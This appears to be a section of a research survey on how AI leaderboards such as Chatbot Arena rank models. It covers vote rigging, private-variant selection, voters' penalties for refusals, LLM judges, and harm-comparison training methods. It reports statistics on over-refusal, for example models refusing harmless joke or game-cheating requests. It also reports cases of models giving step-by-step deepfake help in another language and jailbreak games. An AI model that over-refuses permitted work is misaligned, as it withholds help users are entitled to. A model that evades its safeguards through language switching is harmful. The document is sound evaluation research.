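Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live platform. They entered one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each extends about 20 points either way, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time.

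The model on the leaderboard may differ from the one released to the public. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the platform described Meta's Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and faulted Meta for not making this clearer. The platform then added the public version, which ranked 260th of 427 models in November 2026. Any conclusion about safety drawn from the first entry would have been about a different model from the one Meta released.

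### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's appeared in at most 3.3%. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

More battles narrow a model's confidence interval and give its developer more prompts to train on. To estimate the effect of training on such data, the researchers trained three versions of a model with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Their win rates against Llama-3.1-8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts judged by a language model. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena correctly pointed out that no people voted in this experiment. The results still suggest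 that a developer can train for Arena's prompts without improving the model more generally.

The paper also reports that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the platform officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps its old votes while the prompts change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks shifted changed the final ranking. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that retiring models can change a ranking but not how much it affects Arena.

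### What public data can settle

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Arena complained that the researchers reported open models' share of the leaderboard's data as 8.8%, when the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose share the paper now lists as 8.9%. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

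They also disagree about whether Arena had an "unstated policy" of private testing. Rules that LMSYS published in March 2024 let developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them, but did not explicitly allow them to test several variants. Arena's reply promised that a future policy would explicitly allow this for every developer, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later did.

Public data can't show how much private testing raised real scores, because the platform removes private battles from the data it releases. The public data also can't show whether every developer knew it could test many variants.

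The platform has since changed several of its rules. It promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* still gave more battles to models with higher scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, made sampling typically uniform, though new and leading models may be sampled more often. Scores from private tests now count as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the model's release. A developer that offers early public access on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

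The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation), which could easily change how often the model refuses. Arena's current wording doesn't include this permission. Neither version sets a fixed limit on private variants or requires developers to publish all their scores, both of which Singh and colleagues had recommended.

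Arena sometimes changes which votes count for a model already on a leaderboard. In July 2026, it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward, without giving a reason in its changelog.

### Rigged and careless votes

Huang and colleagues summarise several studies of rigged or careless votes. Rui Min and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can work out which model wrote an anonymous answer and vote for or against it. Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal (2025) studied careless voters and found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

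The effect of rigged votes on a model's score depends mainly on how many honest votes the model has. Suppose a model wins half its honest votes, and someone adds 300 rigged wins against equally rated opponents. Its score rises by about 2 points if it has 43,000 honest votes, and by about 32 if it has 3,000.

Singh and colleagues list the platform's defences as bot detection, limits on votes from one IP address, and detection of malicious users. Yangsibo Huang's team also proposed user authentication.

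### Compared with the gaps between today's leaders

Arena's text leaderboard for 22 November 2026 ranks 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). The top ten models have scores from 1501 to 1527. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 7 points. Within the top ten, no gap between adjacent models exceeds 8 points, and six of the nine gaps are 3 points or less.

| Change or gap | Points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
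| Deleting two big upset losses from a model with 5,000 votes | 0.3 | Calculation |
| 300 rigged wins for a model with 43,000 votes | 2 | Calculation |
| First place to second | 7 | Current leaderboard |
| Best of 50 private tests with 3,000 votes | about 11 | Arena's estimate |
| One model entered twice | 17 | Experiment by Singh and colleagues |
| First place to tenth | 26 | Current leaderboard |
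| 300 rigged wins for a model with 3,000 votes | 32 | Calculation |
| Two variants of one model | 38 | Experiment by Singh and colleagues |

An 11-point gain would bring the tenth model level with the third. Such small gains can change the order near the top because voters barely distinguish the leading models. The first model is 26 points ahead of the tenth, yet its expected win rate against it is only 53.7%. None of these effects would bring Granite 4.1 8B, which scores 1305, near the top.

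The average model now has about 43,000 votes. If the second-placed model has that many, deleting about 370 of its worst upset losses would tie it with the first. Those losses are 0.004% of all votes, close to the percentage Huang and colleagues found. But they are nearly 1% of the model's own votes, which is a fairer measure because most votes don't involve that model.

### A safety ranking from a small share of the votes

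None of these researchers isolated safety-related prompts, so we can only infer how much these effects would matter for a safety ranking. The closest measured example is a small subset of ordinary votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranks 150 models from 45,352 votes. OpenAI's o3 led with a score of 1495 from 635 votes, with an interval of 27 points either way, and the next model was only 13 points behind.

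If 3% of today's votes concern safety, as in the earlier estimates, the average model has about 1,300 safety votes. Scaling o3's interval to that number of votes gives a margin of about 19 points either way. If models were as close in score on safety prompts as they are overall, the intervals of the first- and tenth-ranked models would overlap.

In a ranking based on only the 3% of votes that concern safety, random error would be 5.8 times larger, as calculated earlier, but a fixed number of distorted votes would have 33 times as much effect. Deleting about 11 votes would then close the 7-point gap that takes 370 deletions to close on the full leaderboard, and ten rigged votes would have about the same effect as 300 on the full leaderboard. Votes could also be distorted without anyone acting in bad faith. A few people who enjoy testing what chatbots will refuse could cast a large share of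 the safety votes, and their votes would hardly be independent.

The effect of private testing on the safety score would depend on which score the developer used to choose a variant. With 50 equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, choosing by overall score would inflate the safety score by the same 11 points on average. Choosing by the safety score, with only 90 votes per variant relevant to safety, would inflate it by about 66 points.

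The order of the models may be more stable than these calculations suggest. Models could differ much more in what they refuse than in how much voters like them overall, and most of these distortions would not reverse a 200-point gap on safety-related prompts. Huang and colleagues' method could test this if someone labelled the prompts, since it checks about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer. The test should also delete all of one user's votes at a time, because a few very active users probably threaten such a ranking more than a few unrelated votes do.

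## How arena voters treat refusals

A model that refuses usually loses an arena vote. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch sorted the answers in a set of Chatbot Arena votes into refusals and other kinds, then counted how often each kind won. The votes come from the 57,477-vote release in which deleting two votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. Pasch kept the 49,938 conversations with a single prompt, because in longer ones the user may have changed the request or tried to talk a model out of refusing.

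### Sorting the answers

Pasch separates refusals from disclaimers. An answer with a disclaimer mentions a concern but still attempts the task, as when a model says it doesn't encourage gambling and then gives the betting formulas the user wanted. An answer that declines the request is a refusal even if it offers a legal alternative. Refusals and disclaimers can each be ethical or technical. A technical refusal cites the model's limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. If an answer gives both kinds of reason, it counts as ethical.

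To sort nearly 100,000 answers, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and used them to train a classifier based on RoBERTa-Large, a language model suited to sorting text. It assigned the right one of five categories to 88% of the answers held back from training. The hand-labelled answers came from pairs in which at least one answer contained a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so the classifier may miss refusals worded differently. Its input also included only the first 200 characters of each prompt, so it may miss a dubious request at the end of a long one.

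Mistakes by the classifier could make refusals look more popular than they are. If a tenth of the answers it marked as ethical refusals were really normal answers and won at the normal rate, the true refusals would have won about 5% of votes instead of the 8% Pasch reports.

### How often refusals won

The last column below leaves out ties and follows from the others.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, of decided votes |
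|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that wins 14% of decided votes is rated about 320 points below its opponents. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of votes and technical refusals 13%. So at most about half of the ethical refusals' wins came against normal answers, and the rest against other refusals or disclaimers. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of votes against normal answers, so voters evidently minded a warning much less than getting no help.

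Some of this gap could come from other differences between the answers. Refusals tend to be short, for instance, and the models that refuse most may be better or worse in general. Pasch therefore ran a linear regression that controls for which two models met, the length of both answers, how closely each answer's content matched the prompt, and whether the opponent refused. An ethical refusal went with a win rate 37 percentage points lower and a loss rate 32 points higher. For technical refusals, the figures were 21 and 16. (The effects on winning, losing and tying must add up to zero, so the printed tie effect of 0.5 points for ethical refusals is presumably a misprint for 5.5.)

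A drop of 37 points from a normal win rate of 36% would put the win rate below zero, which is impossible, but a linear formula can produce such a result. The estimate is best read as meaning that an ethical refusal removed nearly all of a model's chance of winning, other things being equal.

A refusal's win rate varied somewhat with its length and its similarity to the prompt. Among ethical refusals, the win rate was 9 points higher with one standard deviation of extra length and 1.6 points higher with one standard deviation of extra similarity. Among technical refusals, it was 2.5 points higher with one standard deviation of extra similarity, and length made no clear difference. The 9-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15. It also describes a larger gap in length than most refusals would show. Pasch appears to measure standard deviations across all answers,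 which vary much more in length than refusals do, so few refusals would be a full standard deviation longer than a typical one.

Still, the direction of this result agrees with other research. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises several user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that offered explanations and alternatives over bare refusals. Longer refusals are more likely to include both explanations and alternatives.

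### Over-refusal, or help that voters wanted

The refusal penalty is a safety concern only if the refusals were right. To check this, Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal. It flagged 796 of the 2,655 prompts and passed the other 1,859, or 70%. The unflagged prompts often asked for things such as light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games. A model that won't explain how to cheat in a video game deserves to lose the vote. On this reading, most of the penalty comes from voters correctly marking down over-refusals, which a safety evaluator should welcome.

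The results on flagged prompts fit this reading less well. Refusals won 11% of votes on them, lost 43% and tied 45%, compared with 7%, 55% and 38% on unflagged prompts. So voters were somewhat kinder to refusals where there was more reason to refuse, but 11% is far below the 36% that normal answers win. The 4-point improvement may not all reflect approval, because the other model is also more likely to refuse an obviously suspect prompt, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against an answer. Pasch's comparison doesn't control for this.

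Voters may have been punishing only over-refusals, even on the flagged prompts, but that would require most of the refusals there to have been over-refusals. Refusals on flagged prompts won 20% of their decided votes. If over-refusals won 5% of decided votes and justified refusals won 50%, about a third of the refusals on flagged prompts would have been justified. If voters instead favoured justified refusals and gave them 80% of decided votes, only a fifth would have been justified.

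Some voters probably wanted help that the model was right to withhold. The tool's categories for sexual and violent content include legal material, so some flagged requests may have been fine to answer, but it seems unlikely that the tool was wrong about most of what it flagged. It also misses some dangerous requests, so some of the 1,859 unflagged refusals were probably justified too.

Pasch also reports results by type of flagged content, but the rows look unreliable. Refusals have identical win, loss and tie rates on the 443 prompts about illicit activity and the 199 about violent illicit activity. The same is true of the 42 sexual prompts and the 234 violent ones. One such match might be chance, but two look more like a copying error. Refusals did best on prompts flagged for hate, winning 17% of votes, but that is only about seven wins on 41 prompts.

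### What refusing costs a model's score

The penalty per refusal is huge, but refusals are rare, so the effect on a model's overall score is modest. Take two models that split the votes evenly on ordinary prompts. On another 3% of prompts, one model refuses and the other answers. The 4% win rate against normal answers is a share of all votes, so if about a fifth of those votes are ties, the refusing model wins 5% of the decided ones. Its overall win rate is

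0.97 × 50% + 0.03 × 5% = 48.65%

The log-odds are −0.054, which puts the model about 9 points behind on Arena's scale. This is enough to change the order near the top of the current leaderboard, where 7 points separate first place from second, but it would hardly be noticeable further down.

A small advantage on ordinary prompts more than makes up for the loss. If the cautious model wins 52% of votes on those prompts, its overall win rate is 0.97 × 52% + 0.03 × 5% = 50.6%, and it leads by 4 rating points. The table gives the loss for shares of prompts other than 3%, along with the win rate on ordinary prompts that would cancel it.

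| Prompts where only one model refuses | Cost to the refusing model | Ordinary win rate that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 points | 50.5% |
| 3% | 9 points | 51.4% |
| 5% | 16 points | 52.4% |
| 10% | 31 points | 55.0% |

A model's rank alone therefore doesn't show how often it refuses. A developer could regain the 9 points just as easily by removing justified refusals as by removing unjustified ones.

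How many points a cautious model loses by refusing also depends on whether its opponents refuse. If half of them refuse the same prompts, and votes between two refusals split evenly, it loses about 5 points instead of 9. If those opponents later refuse less often, the cautious model's score drops even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

### What a voter can't see

On Arena's text leaderboard, people vote on responses to their own prompts. (Arena said its video leaderboards, launched in August 2025, were the first to include votes from other people.) So when a model refuses a dangerous prompt, the person it refused casts the vote. Some of these people are only testing the model and may be pleased when it refuses. But when someone wants help tracking a former partner's phone, the former partner has no vote, and the person asking is unlikely to vote for a model that refuses.

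Voters also can't see what happens after the conversation, so they can't observe any harm to others that a refusal prevents. They may not know whether instructions for making a poison would work, so a fluent but useless recipe can do as well as a workable one, which is far more dangerous. They don't know how many other people will send the same request, or why.

A platform's design can further discourage votes for refusals. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that interrupts ordinary chats to ask users to compare answers. The chat then continues from the answer the user picks. Few people with a task to finish would want to continue from a refusal.

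Ties are even harder to interpret. In Pasch's data, 41% of votes on ethical refusals were ties, compared with 31% for normal answers. Many of the ties on refusals probably came from pairs in which both models refused, and the voter may have found both refusals sensible or both infuriating.

The apparent rating penalty for refusing also depends heavily on how the fit treats ties. With ties left out, ethical refusals win 14% of votes, about what a model rated 320 points below its opponents would win. Counting each tie as half a win raises that share to 28.5% and shrinks the deficit to 160 points. In the worked example, with a fifth of the votes on refusals tied, the same rule would cut the penalty from 9 points to about 7.5.

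The battles that Arena inserts into ordinary chats have no ties, because Arena drops the vote if the user skips. If people tend to skip when both models refuse, most of the refusals left in this part of the data will be ones where the other model answered, and those refusals lose. Scale AI offers separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad", which could distinguish approval from annoyance. But it scores both as half a win for each model, so the distinction doesn't affect the leaderboard.

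### Adjusting for length, formatting and tone

Part of what looks like a refusal penalty could be a dislike of short answers. Arena adjusts its scores for length and formatting with a method called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. The method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences between the two answers, so that the fit can attribute part of a win to style and the rest to the model. The length term starts from the ratio

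(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

with length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dividing by the sum means that 20 tokens against 40 counts as a big difference, while 500 against 520 counts as almost none. LMSYS built similar ratios for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, then normalised them all so that their coefficients are comparable. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. Lists had 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019.

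If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, each standard deviation of the length ratio is worth 0.249 × 173.7 = 43 points. A 40-token refusal against a 400-token answer has a length ratio of −360/440, or −0.82. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.35, that is 2.3 standard deviations, or a disadvantage of about 100 points. If the two models have equal scores, the refusal's predicted chance of winning is therefore 36% instead of 50%, so a loss lowers the refusing model's score by less. The 9-point drop in the worked example shrinks to about 6 points.

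This correction has little to do with safety. It makes the same allowance for a justified refusal, an over-refusal and a terse but correct answer. It also treats length as a matter of presentation, although a refusal is short mainly because it leaves out the help the user asked for. LMSYS acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that length may correlate with real quality in ways the method can't separate.

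Style control adjusts scores less for longer refusals. On the same assumptions, the adjustment is worth about 41 points to a 200-token refusal compared with a 400-token response. Style control therefore gives the most help to the curt refusals that voters in Pasch's data liked least, and somewhat reduces a developer's reward for writing better ones.

When LMSYS introduced style control, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th. Refusals might account for some of this, but the adjustment covers all short answers, so the new ranks don't show how much.

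Arena later tried a version that also adjusts for emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each answer on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 78% of votes against negative ones and 64% against neutral ones. "I can't help with that" would presumably count as neutral or slightly dismissive, so this version would adjust further in its favor. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where users prefer a model that plays along to one that deflects.

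None of these adjustments specifically identifies refusals. LMSYS mentioned common refusal words as a possible addition to the formula, but they were not among the four features it used. Arena's changelog for July to September 2025 describes filters for over-represented prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and for attempts to reveal a model's identity, which removed less than 4%. It lists no filter for refusals, and neither do the entries from May to October 2026. The closest is a September 2025 filter for people who ask a text model to make an image. A text model would normally reply that it can't, so this filter probably removes a fair number of technical refusals.

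A real refusal filter would drop every vote in which either model refused. This would remove the 9-point penalty, but also any penalty for over-refusal, so a model could decline half of its prompts without losing points. The filter would also discard the votes most relevant to safety, those in which one model refused a dangerous request and the other complied.

Adding refusal as a term in the formula would keep those votes and estimate how much voters penalise a refusal. Arena could then update Pasch's result each month by publishing that coefficient, ideally with separate values for requests that a model should decline and for harmless ones.

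### Language-model judges against voters

Many developers now use language models instead of human voters because the models are cheap and fast. But the models judge refusals quite differently from human voters. Researchers showed GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B the same 49,938 pairs of answers and asked each model to pick the better answer in each pair or call a tie.

| Judge | Ethical refusals won, of decided votes | Technical refusals won, of decided votes | Effect of ethical refusal on win rate | Effect of technical refusal on win rate |
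|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 14% | 26% | −32 points | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% | −12 points | −20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% | −23 points | −29 points |

The effects again come from linear regressions. The penalty from voters is 32 points here rather than 37 because these regressions don't control for which models wrote the answers. The penalty grows when that control is added, which suggests that the models that refused most were otherwise better liked than average.

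GPT-4o gave ethical refusals 31% of its votes when ties are counted, nearly four times the 8% that human voters gave them. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4o called far fewer ties. When ties are excluded, its share is 2.8 times the human one. Human voters penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both language-model judges did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the judges were themselves trained to refuse on ethical grounds, but the experiment didn't test this.

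The comparison doesn't show that language-model judges are better at assessing safety, because it doesn't separate justified refusals from over-refusals. The judges may have penalized both less. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, and that the judges prioritized style over safety and factual accuracy.

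*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives an example of a judge's mistake. The prompt asked for tactics for a deepfake advertising campaign that used a brand's spokesperson without permission. Two models refused in English but answered in Telugu, and one gave a step-by-step procedure with a short section on ethics at the end. The judge accepted this answer because it discussed ethics. In Pasch's terms, the answer was an ethical disclaimer, which human voters don't penalize much either.

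Language models are much more reliable when they only have to identify refusals. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared two language-model judges with a human expert on 1,540 answers and found almost complete agreement (a kappa above 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Language models are therefore suitable for finding refusals in a large set of votes, even if their ratings of those refusals are unreliable.

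### Whether newer votes would look the same

The votes Pasch studied concern models that were superseded long ago, and they are very few compared with the more than 82 million that Arena now claims across all its leaderboards. Published analyses of newer votes have concentrated on style. In Scale AI's 2025 data, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Refusals are usually short and quick, so neither finding suggests that they have become popular, but Scale AI's report doesn't examine refusals separately.

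People choose whether to use Arena and what to ask it, and Pasch cautions that they may not represent users in general. Scale AI's users are verified and limited to one account each, but 89% of them have a university degree and their median age is 31. Schoolchildren or their parents might well vote differently on refusals.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do badly partly because they seem to moralise. If so, the problem probably persists, because *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested still justify refusals on ethical grounds, in a way that blames the user. Some refusals have changed, though. In one of *RefusalBench*'s tests, the great majority of refusals by Anthropic's models were blocks by the company's content filter rather than answers written by the model. A voter who sees only an error message has even less reason to choose it, and the battle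 might not produce a valid vote.

Repeating Pasch's analysis on newer votes would take fairly little work. If 2.7% of answers are still ethical refusals, Arena's 2025 release contains about 7,200 of them, nearly three times as many as Pasch had. A language model could find most of them, but someone should check its labels by hand, because one of the judges in *RefusalBench* labeled 58% of answers non-responsive, including long technical ones. People would also have to label the prompts, as in the earlier proposal for testing safety-related votes, and check whether the answer that beat each refusal gave dangerous help.

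## Pairwise comparisons designed to measure harm

Arena asks voters which of two answers they prefer, while other projects ask which is more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports harm comparisons collected at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, about a year before Chatbot Arena published its first leaderboard.

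### Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

The researchers wanted to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In one task, they asked for help with ordinary writing, questions or plans and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (known as red teaming) and picked the more harmful answer, which counted as the loser. The researchers let raters decide what "harmful" meant. Siththaranjan and colleagues later used votes from this project in their experiment on mixed standards.

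Raters compared finished models by chatting with two at once. The researchers converted the win rates into separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, using the same 400-point scale as Arena.

The two questions often had opposite answers. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so those trained mainly on helpfulness tended to favour the answers that red-teaming raters had marked as harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues' models trained on a single standard scored close to chance on the other, but that study used relabelled data and different prompts. Chatbots trained only for helpfulness were also far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

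Refusals scored very well when raters compared answers for harm. Bai and colleagues think a chatbot could earn a very good score on hostile prompts by replying "I can't answer that". Some of their early chatbots even recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed their procedure, in which raters always picked the worse answer and the conversation continued from there. After the first turn, the data therefore contained hardly any examples of a good reply to a dangerous request. Anthropic (2023) later described the general problem that raters often reward evasive answers to unethical requests.

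This reverses the arena result, where ethical refusals won only 14% of decided votes. Changing the question turned refusing from a large disadvantage into an advantage, and curt refusals benefited as much as considerate ones.

### A rule against evasive answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this with a new instruction. Raters still chose the less harmful answer, but when two answers were equally harmless, they were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

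Under the new instruction, the harmlessness scores of the helpful-only chatbot and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were much closer together than in the April 2022 paper. The second chatbot's harmlessness score also fell during the later stages of its training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which raters were now supposed to mark down.

An absolute rating of harm in the same paper suggests that the chatbot was getting less dangerous, although its falling score alone would suggest the opposite. The ratings came from the project behind *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which released 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. In each attack, a person tried to get a single model to say something harmful, then rated their success from 0 to 4. The *Constitutional AI* team trained a language model to predict this rating and applied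 it to 256 answers to each of 64 hostile prompts. Elo scores can't provide an absolute measure of harm because they have no zero. By this rating, the chatbot trained to be both helpful and harmless became steadily less harmful, while the helpful-only chatbot got worse by both measures.

A safer model can score lower in this way because comparisons between answers with similar levels of harm can outweigh its advantage in safety, as in the earlier calculation for dangerous prompts. As models get safer, more comparisons are between two safe answers, so the rule about evasiveness has more influence on a score that is still called harmlessness.

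The instruction may not explain the whole change. The raters now came from a different company, and the researchers had improved the underlying models since the April paper. Raters also wrote their own prompts for the Elo comparisons, while the absolute ratings used the 64 selected prompts. A cleaner test would show raters the same pairs of answers under both instructions.

### Adding a zero point

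In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters first label each of two answers by itself, and may call it safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank the two answers for harmlessness and, independently, for helpfulness. If one answer gives dangerous help and the other declines, the dangerous answer can rank higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness, and the data include both results.

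The safety labels give the harm scores a fixed zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains how this works. Each answer gets a cost, which is a Bradley-Terry score for harm. The fit also includes an imaginary reference answer with a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and treats every safety label as a comparison with it. This gives two formulas:

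P(A judged more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(cost of B − cost of A))

P(A labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cost of A))

If one pair of answers has harm scores of 3 and 2, and another has scores of −2 and −3, raters would judge the first answer in each pair more harmful 73% of the time. Comparisons within each pair would therefore give the same result. But raters would label the answers in the first pair unsafe 95% and 88% of the time, compared with 12% and 5% in the second.

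Frick and colleagues also used an imaginary bad chatbot to set a zero for arena scores, but that zero represented an answer voters disliked. Here, zero is the raters' own border between safe and unsafe, so the share of a model's answers with a cost above zero would estimate how often it gives harmful answers. The estimate would still depend on the raters' idea of risk and on how well the fitted costs apply to new answers.

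Safe RLHF uses the costs to train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its cost within a limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that training on separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences produced a chatbot clearly better at both than training on single preferences did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit. Even such a guarantee would cover only the fitted cost, so it would miss any harm that raters hadn't recognised.

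### From human raters to model judges

Language models now make many of the harm comparisons that people used to make. *Constitutional AI* began this shift for training data by having a language model make 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, each based on one of 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons and judged the finished chatbots.

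Model judges can also label answers one at a time. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) asks its judge whether a single answer is harmful, yes or no. The judge considers whether the answer is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. For Reddit questions, the paper instead shows the judge two answers and asks which would get more upvotes. This seems sensible because popularity is relative, while a developer usually needs to know whether an answer is harmful at all. However, a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a rude remark from workable instructions for a crime.

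### Platforms that ask the public about safety

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes Safety Arena, a platform similar to Chatbot Arena but built for safety. A user types a prompt, can apply one of 12 built-in modifications to make it more adversarial, and sees answers from two anonymous models. The user rates the answers for helpfulness and safety, then chooses one model to continue the conversation with. Tutorials explain the risks to look for, and an AI tool offers an analysis of the answers. The tool may help people who don't know whether an answer is dangerous, but it also means the ratings aren't fully independent human judgements.

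Li and colleagues say the ratings contribute to separate safety and helpfulness scores, but they don't give a formula for either. The first leaderboard ranked 26 models using only automated tests, because the platform had just launched and had too little data to include. So Safety Arena hasn't yet provided evidence that public votes on safety produce a trustworthy ranking of models.

The leaderboard itself has a published formula for combining a safety score x with a performance score y, both between 0 and 1:

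overall score = 1 − √( ((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2 )

This formula measures how close a model comes to being perfect at both safety and performance. A model with 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for performance gets 0.64, while one with 0.7 for each gets 0.70, although both average 0.7. The formula discourages developers from neglecting safety to raise performance. But it requires a scale on which 1 means perfectly safe, so votes on which answer is safer could be used only if combined with absolute labels.

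RedTeam Arena dispenses with preference votes altogether. In its first game, Bad Words, a player tries to get a model to say a forbidden word. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) treats each round as a match between the player on one side and a model and a prompt on the other:

P(player wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(model's score + prompt's score − player's score))

After each round, an Elo-style update moves the player's score in one direction and the other two scores equally far in the opposite direction. With 50 models and 100 prompts, this method needs only 150 scores, while a separate score for each combination of model and prompt would mean 5,000 scores and require far more data. But the method assumes that a prompt adds the same difficulty for every model, which would be wrong for a model that swears freely but never repeats a slur.

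The result of a round is also easier to judge than the harm in an answer, because the model either said the word or didn't. (The announcement records a player's win "if the player won (or forfeited)", which taken literally would count giving up as beating the model. Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform* repeats the wording.) The share of rounds a model loses is a failure rate, so the platform could report it as an absolute figure alongside the scores. But that figure would depend on who played, and would rise if better players joined.

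LMSYS reported thousands of players at launch but offered no conclusions about which models were safer. It said that easily persuaded models aren't necessarily worse, because being easier to control can be good or bad depending on the use. That view is reasonable for a game about swear words. A high score shows that a model resists this kind of persuasion, but not how it handles a plain request for something dangerous or how often it refuses harmless requests.

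### Ranking harmful answers within a model

A model judge can also rank individual answers. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) needed clearly harmful answers for testing repairs to language models. They collected 122,512 answers by putting 15,314 prompts to eight open models. They then kept the 6,380 that WildGuard, a classifier for harm and refusal, labelled as both unsafe and responsive to the harmful request.

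The researchers then ranked each model's answers separately. They showed a language-model judge random pairs of answers and asked which was more harmful, giving priority to answers that were direct, complete and practically useful. Elo scores were roughly stable after about 40 comparisons per answer, so the researchers used at least 50. For 6,380 answers, that comes to at least about 160,000 comparisons, which would be a lot of unpleasant work for human raters.

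A rough calculation suggests that, with the K of 40 that the researchers used, even a stable score would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 59 points, however many matches the answer played. The scores are therefore too imprecise to separate answers ranked close together, but good enough for a shortlist. People then reviewed the top 200 answers for each model and kept 50 of them, for a final collection of 400.

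These scores can't show which of the eight models is safest. Each model's answers are ranked separately, so an answer from Llama and one from Gemma could both score 1,200 without being equally harmful. Every model also contributes exactly 50 answers to the final collection, however rarely it failed. WildGuard kept 5.2% of all answers in the filtering step, and calculating this percentage for each model would give rates that can be compared across models, at least for prompts of this kind.

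### Comparisons and labels side by side

Comparisons avoid one weakness of absolute ratings. If a strict rater scores an answer's harmfulness as 3 out of 4 and a lenient one scores it as 1, a model that happens to get strict raters will look more harmful. *Constitutional AI* warns of this problem with its own 0–4 scores. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers, so general strictness cancels out.

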